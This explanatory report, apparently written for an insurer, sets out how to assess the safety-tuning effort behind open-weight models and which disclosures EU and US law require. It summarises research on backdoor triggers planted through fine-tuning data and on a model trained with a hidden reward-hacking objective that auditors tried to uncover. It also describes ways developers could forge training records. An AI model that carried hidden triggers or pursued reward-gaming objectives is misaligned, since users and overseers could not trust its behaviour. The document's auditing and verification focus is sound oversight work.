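The durability of safety tuning may be weak evidence of the developer's effort. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models tended to stay safer after fine-tuning if their developers had used more safety data. But safety tuning also lasted longer when its examples were unlike the later task than when they resembled it. Without the developer's safety data, the insurer can't tell whether a model stayed safe because it was trained on many safety examples or merely because those examples were unlike claims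 files.

The pattern of losses might indicate where a developer directed its safety work. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, fine-tuning on harmless data consistently did more damage in some categories than in others, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weakest. The researchers suggest that the developers may have used less safety data for these categories, or that the pretraining data could explain the difference. Weak resistance to fraud is a concern for an insurer whatever the cause.

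### Filtering as more durable work

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because the knowledge behind them is still in the model. Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data leaves much less for later training to bring back. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The paper reports that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining, and it found no loss of unrelated abilities.

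The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Casper and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, add that the filter discarded many harmless documents. They also warn that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. It is unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. They don't expect any safeguard to be permanent, since enough further training can undo it, and the realistic aim is to make undoing it expensive.

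Filtering is also one of the few kinds of alignment work that outsiders can look for directly in a public base model. The base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so a specialist could ask it about a subject and see whether the knowledge is missing. A surprising gap in an otherwise capable model would suggest deliberate filtering, but it wouldn't show how hard the developer had worked, because effective filtering can take little effort.

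This matters more to a government assessing the release of Mistral Large 4 than to a regional insurer. The insurer's main risks are bad advice and leaks of private information, which developers can't prevent by removing a scientific field from the training data.

### An audit with and without the weights

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much deeper access to a model helps investigators. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting their known flaws. They asked four teams who knew nothing about this training to investigate the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could use the model only through an interface, did not.

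The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activations into patterns that people can try to interpret. The result gives some support to the argument that auditors need more than an interface. But the comparison group had only one team, so skill or luck could explain part of the difference. It's also unclear how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because the three successful teams had both.

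The insurer has the weights but not the data. It could use sparse autoencoders on Llama 3, but they are difficult to use well and weaker at finding rare behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test in which the autoencoders' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when only 1% of the examples contained the target concept. A company with no specialists would probably learn more from another week of testing on real claims files.

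### What to retest after adapting a model

The simplest way to preserve a model's safety tuning is to leave the weights alone. If the insurer can get good enough results by putting its terms and sample letters in the prompt, it only has to retest the model when it changes the prompt. Those retests are still necessary because, as Peng and colleagues found with Mistral, removing a system prompt can make a model much less cautious.

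If the insurer fine-tunes the model, it should run the same harmful and legitimate prompts before and after, with the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings. It should measure both the violation rate and the false refusal rate, since a model that has become more helpful with injury claims may also be more helpful to someone inventing an injury. Fraud should get the most prompts, because harmless training easily weakened safety in that category in Qi and colleagues' study. The insurer should also repeat its tests of long conversations and long files, where the model's later behavior may matter more than a change in its opening words.

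If the insurer trains the model again, even on the same data, it must test the new copy too, because a different random seed can change the result. Fraser and colleagues also found that results varied more between test runs after fine-tuning than before, so the insurer should run the test several times. Quantising the model to very low precision can add to the risk. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which 2-bit models were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

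Mixing safety examples into the training data can reduce the damage. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on general instructions alone, 31.8% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst rating. This fell to 19.7% with 500 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more did not reliably help. These rates are still too high for the insurer to skip the retest.

A good result is weaker evidence if someone else supplied the training data. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, a model with a planted trigger gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it. An insurer that hires a contractor to adapt its model should therefore ask for the complete training set and keep a copy of the original weights to compare with the new version if it starts to behave strangely.

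## Checking the training process itself

The insurer can require a contractor to hand over the training set, but it can't require this of Meta or Mistral. A few developers publish their training records voluntarily. Their releases show what direct evidence of alignment work looks like, and how much an outsider still can't see even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

### Two models with public training records

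The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released Olmo 3 in 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage, along with the training logs. Ai2 tuned a Think version, which writes out its reasoning, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. It trained both with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

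Apertus comes from the Swiss public consortium that Mozilla mentioned, led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. It has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its data, code and checkpoints are also public. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, explain that anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model, so they filtered toxic text and personal information out of the pretraining data. They then used supervised fine-tuning, followed by a preference stage that treated ordinary and controversial subjects differently.

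An existing reward model scored answers to 380,537 ordinary prompts. For 72,698 controversial prompts, a Qwen model scored answers from 1 to 9 on how well they followed the Swiss AI Charter. The team wrote the charter's 11 principles and tested them in a survey of 163 Swiss residents. Apertus also generated ten answers to each prompt. A training answer's reward was the share of those ten that scored no higher than it did, so an answer that matched or beat eight of them received a reward of 0.8.

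### Counting the safety examples

With Olmo 3, anyone can do the count that the insurer would like to do for Llama 3. Ai2 lists three datasets under safety, and their sizes add up as follows:

| Model and stage | All examples or prompts | Safety examples | Safety score after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | 86,224 (3.8%) | 64.8 |
| Think 32B, preference optimisation | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) | 65.3 |
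| Think 32B, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | No safety category | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |
| Instruct 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) | 89.5 |
| Instruct 7B, preference optimisation | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) | 89.9 |
| Instruct 7B, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | No safety category | 87.6 |

These numbers overstate the human work. For the Think model, Ai2 reused safety prompts from its earlier Tülu 3 project and had DeepSeek R1 write the reasoning and answers. An outsider can't detect such borrowing from a model's refusal.

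The count also doesn't show where the model's safety came from. Preference optimisation used nearly 12,000 safety examples and raised the Think model's safety score by half a point, while reinforcement learning, which had no safety category, raised it by 3.5 points. Ai2 then continued the same run for 21 days on 224 processors, and the score rose another 14.8 points. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss this gain. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3 and may concern safety, which a researcher could check because the prompts are public. However, reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct model's score by 2.3 points.

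Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 became safer during its last three weeks of reinforcement learning. The Olmo result makes this more believable, but it also makes the improvement weaker evidence of deliberate safety work.

A developer's categories can mislead, as they do in the Apertus data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list CoCoNot, which Ai2 counts as safety data, under general instructions, and they put 46,808 examples labelled "Chat/Safety" under mathematics and reasoning. Depending on how many of those 46,808 concern safety, the data include between about 11,000 and 57,800 safety examples, or 0.3% to 1.4% of the supervised data. Their text also gives the whole set as about 3.8 million examples, but their table adds up to 4.18 million. Anyone can settle both points by downloading the data.

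### Repeating a stage

An outsider with enough money can go further and repeat a training stage. For the 32B Think model, Ai2 tried four learning rates in supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and merged two of the resulting checkpoints. Repeating two such runs would take about 18,400 processor-hours, or $37,000 at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumes. A university could retrain the model without the safety examples and measure how much its behaviour changed, which would reveal more about the value of those examples than counting them.

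Comparing checkpoints costs far less. A researcher could run XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after each training stage to see which stage introduced the false refusals. For Llama 3, outsiders can compare only the base model and the finished model.

### What full publication leaves out

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first 32B Think model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million. Pretraining took roughly 47 of those days and post-training nine. The estimate mostly covers the use of a finished recipe and leaves out salaries and the research that produced the recipe. About the closest the researchers come to recording staff time is a footnote on why Ai2 limited one source of chat prompts to 35% of a mixture, where they joke that anyone who had read those prompts for a month would do the same.

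Ai2 reports some failures, including an updated method for judging preference pairs that made the model worse, but readers can't tell how many other experiments it abandoned. The quality of its decisions is even harder to document. Ai2 chose between checkpoints partly by "vibe tests", in which staff questioned the model and judged its behaviour themselves. The Apertus team revised its supervised data eight times and inspected samples by hand. Outsiders can study the final mixture, but they can't tell how carefully the team read the samples.

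Publishing a dataset also doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. Ai2 has little reason to deceive anyone about this, but a company facing demanding buyers or regulators might publish a clean dataset and train on another.

### Proving which data a developer used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to catch such a company. It needs a verifier whom the developer trusts with its secrets, such as an audit firm or a public agency. The procedure works like this:

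1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every training example, which works like the checksum of a file. The developer joins these hashes to a random number *r* and hashes the result to obtain a seed: *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*), where ∘ means joining end to end.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
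4. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that it produces the reported starting weights and order.
5. The verifier samples about 1% of the examples and tests whether the model memorised them at the right time.
6. The verifier retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The seed ties the training run to one dataset. If the developer later claimed to have used different data, the hashes of that data would give a different order, which would not match the saved checkpoints.

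The memorisation test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*:

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

Choi and colleagues found that M, which measures how strongly a model has memorized an example, is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that example, then falls as the model forgets. If the developer claims to have used an example between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, M should jump at the seventh. Retraining is a stricter check, but it never reproduces the model exactly because processors introduce small random differences, so the verifier has to set a tolerance based on how much repeated honest runs differ.

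"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" estimates that the seed check and memorisation tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 18 checkpoints, so retraining the segment between two consecutive checkpoints would add about 5.6% of the original compute.

### Which false claims the tests caught

Choi and colleagues then played the part of a dishonest developer:

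| False claim | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two runs to hide the data used in the second | A sudden jump in the weights; no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints had not memorised their data |
| Training on extra, undisclosed data | An unusually large change in the weights, then retraining; the memorisation test missed it |
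| Claiming more data than the model was trained on | Too few of the claimed examples memorised, which tells the verifier where to retrain |

Undisclosed data are the hardest to detect because the verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. If a developer added data in half of the 18 stretches, retraining three at random would have a 90% chance of including an affected one. If it added data in only one, the chance would fall to 17%. Larger additions detectably change the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger, so this kind of proof would not protect the insurer from one.

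For alignment work, the most relevant lie is a developer's claim to have trained on safety data that it left out. The smallest omission in the experiments was 5% of a stretch, close to the 3.8% share of safety examples in Olmo 3's supervised data. A verifier could improve its chances of detecting the lie by sampling mainly from the safety examples. But the experiments covered only pretraining, on models with up to a billion parameters. Memorisation also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, so the test might work less well on fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

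The procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The model generates its own training answers during that stage, so the developer has no complete dataset to hash beforehand. This is a serious gap, given how much Olmo's safety score rose during reinforcement learning.

### Attacks on proof of learning

The idea grew out of proof of learning, a 2021 proposal for settling who owns a model. The owner keeps checkpoints as evidence of having done the computation to train it, and a verifier repeats a few stretches of the training to check them. This works only if a thief who has the finished weights can't forge a training history with less computation than honest training takes.

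Forgers can fake a proof-of-learning by choosing "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model, or by altering or reordering the training examples so that each step moves the weights where they want. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented early attacks of this kind. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argued that earlier forgeries were impossible to reproduce or easy to block by changing the verifier's settings, and introduced forgeries that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. It concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep learning finds its solutions.

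The seed blocks both tricks because the developer can't choose the starting weights and doesn't know in advance what the weights will be when training reaches a given example. Choi and colleagues still describe their tests as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### Tests inside secure hardware

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that tests models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, so anyone can check which model got which score.

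The test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, stored at four bits per weight, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for an unquantised copy on an ordinary graphics processor. Its accuracy on a knowledge test was lower, at 51.4% compared with 58.9%, mainly because of the quantisation and a shorter context.

The sealed system was about 110 times slower than the graphics processor and cost about 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the price of running the model on an ordinary processor without the protection. They expect sealed graphics processors to bring the overhead down to about five times. Users must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon.

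Even the slow version would be affordable for a small model. Running 4,000 prompts with 300-token answers would cost about $70 and take a little over a week. With such a system, Meta could keep its safety prompts secret and still prove that its violation rates came from the weights it released. Such a proof would also have answered the complaint about Llama 4's benchmark scores.

Besides testing how the finished model behaves, Schnabl and colleagues use the hardware to certify that one model is a quantised copy of another, and they suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. A developer might then prove that the released weights came from fine-tuning a particular base model on a particular safety dataset. Their prototype doesn't do this, and they note that the sealed graphics processors available to them couldn't yet work together on one large model.

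### What a signature proves

A matching hash shows that the insurer has the file the developer described. With model signing, the developer also signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the key belongs to Meta, a valid signature proves that Meta issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature on the model file helps protect against a modified copy uploaded under a familiar name. It proves nothing about training, because Meta could also sign a model with no safety tuning. A signature on Mistral's first instruct model would have been valid even though the model was released without any moderation mechanism.

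### What Meta and Mistral could still prove

Some of these methods would work on existing models, provided the companies kept their records:

| Method | What the company would disclose, and to whom | Llama 3 70B | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count safety examples | Post-training data, to the public or an auditor | Still possible | Still possible, but the count may miss what reinforcement learning did |
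| Compare checkpoints | Weights from before and after safety tuning, to the public or an auditor | Possible if Meta saved them | Possible for the last three weeks if Mistral kept the October preview |
| Retrain a stage | Data, code, settings and starting weights, to an auditor with suitable hardware | Possible | Harder, because much of the late training was reinforcement learning |
| Full proof of training data | All of the above, plus a seed fixed in advance, to a trusted auditor | Too late, unless Meta happened to fix such a seed | Too late in the same way, and unsuitable for reinforcement learning |
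| Test in secure hardware | Test results, to everyone; the prompts can stay secret | Possible, at least with a quantised copy | Possible in principle, but the model is far larger than the prototype could handle |
| Sign the files | A signature and public key, to everyone | Possible | Possible |

Llama 3 is better suited to a training-data audit than Mistral Large 4. Meta tuned it for safety with supervised examples and preference pairs, which are fixed datasets that an auditor could examine and reuse. The base model is also public, so Meta couldn't invent a convenient starting point for post-training. Meta could still, in theory, alter or reorder the examples to forge the steps between the base model and the final one.

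Both companies would probably object to revealing trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes at first and running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would also need hardware that can reproduce part of the original run, which would be difficult for a model like Mistral Large 3, trained on 3,000 processors. Choi and colleagues propose an alternative in which the developer retrains a segment chosen by the verifier and saves checkpoints more often, so that the verifier has to repeat only a small part of it.

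The insurer can't carry out these audits itself, but it can ask for the results. For Llama 3, the most useful results would be the number and source of the safety examples, and test scores from just before and after safety tuning. For Mistral Large 4, it should ask for violation and false refusal rates for both the preview and the final weights.

For their next models, Meta and Mistral could publish a hash of the planned dataset on the day training begins. The hash would be a single line of text that reveals nothing about the data, and it would keep them from passing off a different dataset as the original if an auditor later asked to see it.

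## What law and independent audits require developers to show

EU law requires Meta and Mistral to document part of what they did, though they don't have to publish a hash of their training data. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. The insurer has a right to see only some of the documents these companies must produce.

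### Four documents and their readers

The central provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to prepare four things:

| Document | What it covers | Who can see it | Can the insurer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Training and testing process; evaluation results | EU and national authorities, on request | No |
| Integration documents (Annex XII) | Capabilities, limitations, technical requirements, data | Companies that build the model into an AI system | Yes, unless the provider is exempt |
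| Copyright policy | How the provider complies with EU copyright law | Article 53 doesn't require publication | Only if the provider agrees |
| Training summary | The content used for training | Everyone | Yes |

The insurer could answer many of its questions about effort from the technical documentation. Annex XI requires a description of the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data and the compute. For the most powerful models, it also requires a detailed account of red-teaming and of changes such as alignment and fine-tuning. But the provider shows the documentation only to national authorities and the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models), which must keep it confidential.

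The insurer has a better claim to the integration documents. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists their minimum contents, which include the licence, the model's size, and the type, origin and curation of the data used for training and testing. *Annex XII* doesn't mention violation rates, false refusals or red-teaming. However, Article 53 also requires the documents to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The insurer could argue that it can't understand these limitations without knowing how often the model refuses legitimate questions. The provider could reply that it has covered everything on the list, and it may also withhold trade secrets.

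An insurer in the EU that sets up a claims assistant on its own server probably qualifies as an integrator, because the Act treats a company that puts a system into service under its own name as its provider. If the insurer buys a finished assistant instead, it will have to ask the vendor. A model provider can also meet this duty with a good public model card, so the insurer should check the download page before writing to anyone.

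### The exemption for open-source models

Providers don't have to prepare the technical or integration documents if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that lawmakers regarded such releases as already transparent. The Commission concedes that these releases may reveal little about the training data, so the summary remains compulsory.

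Releasing a model's weights reveals little about its safety testing, yet the exemption for fully open models covers the documents that would describe that testing. A practitioner may therefore have a weaker claim to information about a fully open model than about one with a restrictive licence.

According to the guidelines, a licence qualifies for the exemption only if anyone may freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer can require users to credit it and can include proportionate safety restrictions. The licence does not qualify if it limits the model to non-commercial use, caps the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Charging for access also rules out the exemption, but selling optional support does not.

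### Applying the test to the licences

Llama 3 fails because of its user limit. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that a company with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has to request a licence, which Meta can refuse. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same threshold. This limit has nothing to do with safety, although the acceptable use policy that Meta attaches to these licences might count as a safety restriction.

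According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering Muse Spark Open or its outputs to others through an API. Mistral also requires a separate agreement from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service. Both requirements closely match the Commission's example of a separate licence for a particular use.

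| Release | Restriction | Does the licence qualify? | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 2024 | User ceiling | No | By 2 August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 2, November 2024 version | Non-commercial use | No | By 2 August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None (Apache 2.0) | Yes | Now |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Separate agreement for larger companies that offer it through an API | Almost certainly not | Now |
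| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Separate agreement to offer it as a service | Almost certainly not | Now |

The later deadline applies to models that companies put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. An insurer that chooses Llama 3 today may therefore have to wait until August 2027 to insist on the integration documents. Even then, the Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain old models, and a provider that no longer has some of the information for its training summary can leave gaps if it explains them.

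These answers follow the Commission's interpretation, which isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means by a free and open-source licence.

Under the original Llama 3 licence, the insurer can't use Llama's answers to improve another company's language model, so it couldn't have Llama write refusals for tuning a Mistral model. The $20 million clause in the Muse Spark Open licence shouldn't affect an assistant for the insurer's own staff, but it could apply if the insurer offered the assistant to independent brokers through an API.

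### When a model counts as a systemic risk

A model loses the exemption, whatever its licence, if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The guidelines give an approximate formula for some large models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

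The formula is for models that use all their parameters on every token. The October 2026 models use only a fraction of theirs on each token, so a fairer estimate counts only the active ones. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Large 4 has 52 billion, according to news.at, and would reach it after about 32 trillion.

We can check Large 4 another way, because KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 NVIDIA processors. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware:

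*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of processors, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each processor's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed achieved. In one worked example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for NVIDIA's H100, and 50% utilisation. At those rates, 3,800 processors would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 62 days, and newer chips would take less time. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, but news.at found no statement of its status in Mistral's documents.

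Whether a model counts as a systemic risk matters more for the authorities than for the insurer. Providers of systemic-risk models have to notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Large 4's licence appears to rule out the open-source exemption, so Mistral would owe the insurer the integration documents whether or not the model is a systemic risk. Large 3's licence does qualify for the exemption, so the insurer's right to the documents depends on whether that model counts as a systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which the insurer can consult.

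Compute figures reported under these rules still wouldn't show how much testing a developer did. The Commission's method leaves out evaluations and red-teaming because they don't make the model more capable. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the method also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so Muse Glimmer's total need not include the training of Muse Spark.

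### The code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Mistral signed it, but Meta declined. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The European Commission's (2025) transparency chapter covers the integration documents and the part of the technical documentation that applies to every provider. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks, then a report on each model with its evaluations, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

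The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks, but Mistral may have a framework that outsiders have not seen. If it has a systemic-risk model, it should have sent a framework to the AI Office. The insurer can ask Mistral whether such a framework exists and request the public summary.

Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties as Mistral. The Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing may reduce a fine, but whether a company signed doesn't show how much safety work it did.

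### Complaints and fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and order a provider to change a model or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop new downloads but would not remove copies people already have. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

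The insurer can use these powers indirectly, because a company that builds on a model may file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it believes the provider has broken the rules. If Mistral refused to supply any integration documents for Large 4, for example, the insurer could complain, and the AI Office could then examine records that the insurer has no right to see. A complaint that Mistral had done too little alignment work would be much harder to support, because Article 53 sets no minimum number of safety examples or hours of testing.

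### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. With each new model above the compute threshold, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from both documents.

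Meta easily meets the revenue condition. Whether it must report on Muse Spark Open depends on the compute used, including any reinforcement learning and later tuning. By the same formula, the model would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it may well fall below it. Large 4 would need about 320 trillion, which would take more than 600 days on 3,800 H100 processors at 50% utilisation. The law therefore probably doesn't require a report on either October model.

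New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is modelled largely on California's law. The state laws focus on catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons, so even a complete report could omit what an insurer most needs to know, including how the model responds to an injured claimant or a suspected fraud.

### What an independent auditor could examine

None of these public documents lets a reader compare a company's claims with its internal records. An auditor could do so under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

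For Muse Spark Open, an auditor could look up what Meta meant by "additional" safety training. The records might show how many examples Meta added, which failures it was trying to fix, and how the false refusal rate changed. For Large 4, an auditor could check whether Mistral repeated its partners' tests after the last three weeks of reinforcement learning. Auditors could also interview staff and read about versions that either company decided not to release.

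In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Fortune (2026) describes Level 1 as some third-party testing with limited access, similar to what AI companies already arrange, and Level 4 as strong enough to support international agreements. The paper's summary recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It also says audits should cover a company's released products, its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

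A Level 1 audit might add little to what the insurer can already read, because an assessor with limited access may see only the finished model. The insurer should therefore ask what records the assessor saw before relying on the audit. Brundage also leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits, so he has an interest in the idea, but that doesn't weaken the case for checking a company's records.

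Developers tend to describe outside assessment more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says third-party assessments can strengthen confidence in safety claims and supply expertise a company lacks, but can't replace its internal work. The group's report doesn't cover broader audits. The outside testing of Muse Spark and Large 4 was also of this narrower kind, and none of it audited how Meta or Mistral trained its open model or decided to release it.

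EU law has no general requirement for independent audits, although Fortune reports that some people read one into the code and into the Act's "conformity assessments" for high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives social benefits. For most of those uses, the Act lets the system's provider carry out the assessment itself. The assessment also applies to the finished system, so an insurer that used a model to price health insurance could have to document its own testing without learning how Meta or Mistral tested the model.

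### What the insurer can request

A request for specific documents is harder to answer with a general statement about responsible AI. The insurer could send both companies this list:

| Request | Basis | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Integration documents for the exact version | Annex XII, for Muse Spark Open and Large 4 now | Limits on use, technical requirements, and the origin and curation of the data |
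| Source of the safety-tuning data | Annex XII's entry on training data | Whether people or another model wrote the examples; their number, if the company will give it |
| Violation and false refusal rates | Article 53's requirement to explain limitations | Number of prompts, system prompt, judge, and whether any filters were on |
| Summary of the risk framework and model report | The code for Mistral, if the model is a systemic risk; voluntary for Meta | Release thresholds and results before and after safeguards |
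| Outside assessors' findings | Voluntary | Who tested which version, what they could see, and which failures remained |
| Checksums of the tested files | Voluntary | Codes that match the insurer's own download |

For Llama 3, everything on the list is voluntary until August 2027, although Meta's technical paper already covers part of it. For Large 4, KIberblick reports that Mistral plans to publish a detailed technical report, which the insurer could read before deciding what to ask.

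The insurer has more room to negotiate contract terms if it pays for something, such as support from Mistral or installation by a software company. It could ask the supplier to agree to these terms:

- The supplier confirms that the safety results it provides come from files with the listed checksums.
- It tells the insurer within ten working days if it learns of a serious safety failure in that version.
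- It passes on any documents it receives from the developer.
- It keeps its own test records for as long as the insurer uses the model, and for an agreed period afterwards.
- If the assistant causes serious harm, it opens those records to an independent auditor bound by confidentiality.

The last term follows Holmström's idea of paying for an investigation only after a bad result, so it costs little unless something goes wrong. A regional insurer is unlikely to get Meta or Mistral to agree to all five terms. A software company competing for the insurer's contract has more reason to agree, but it can open only its own records, so the insurer should also ask which of the developer's records the company has seen.
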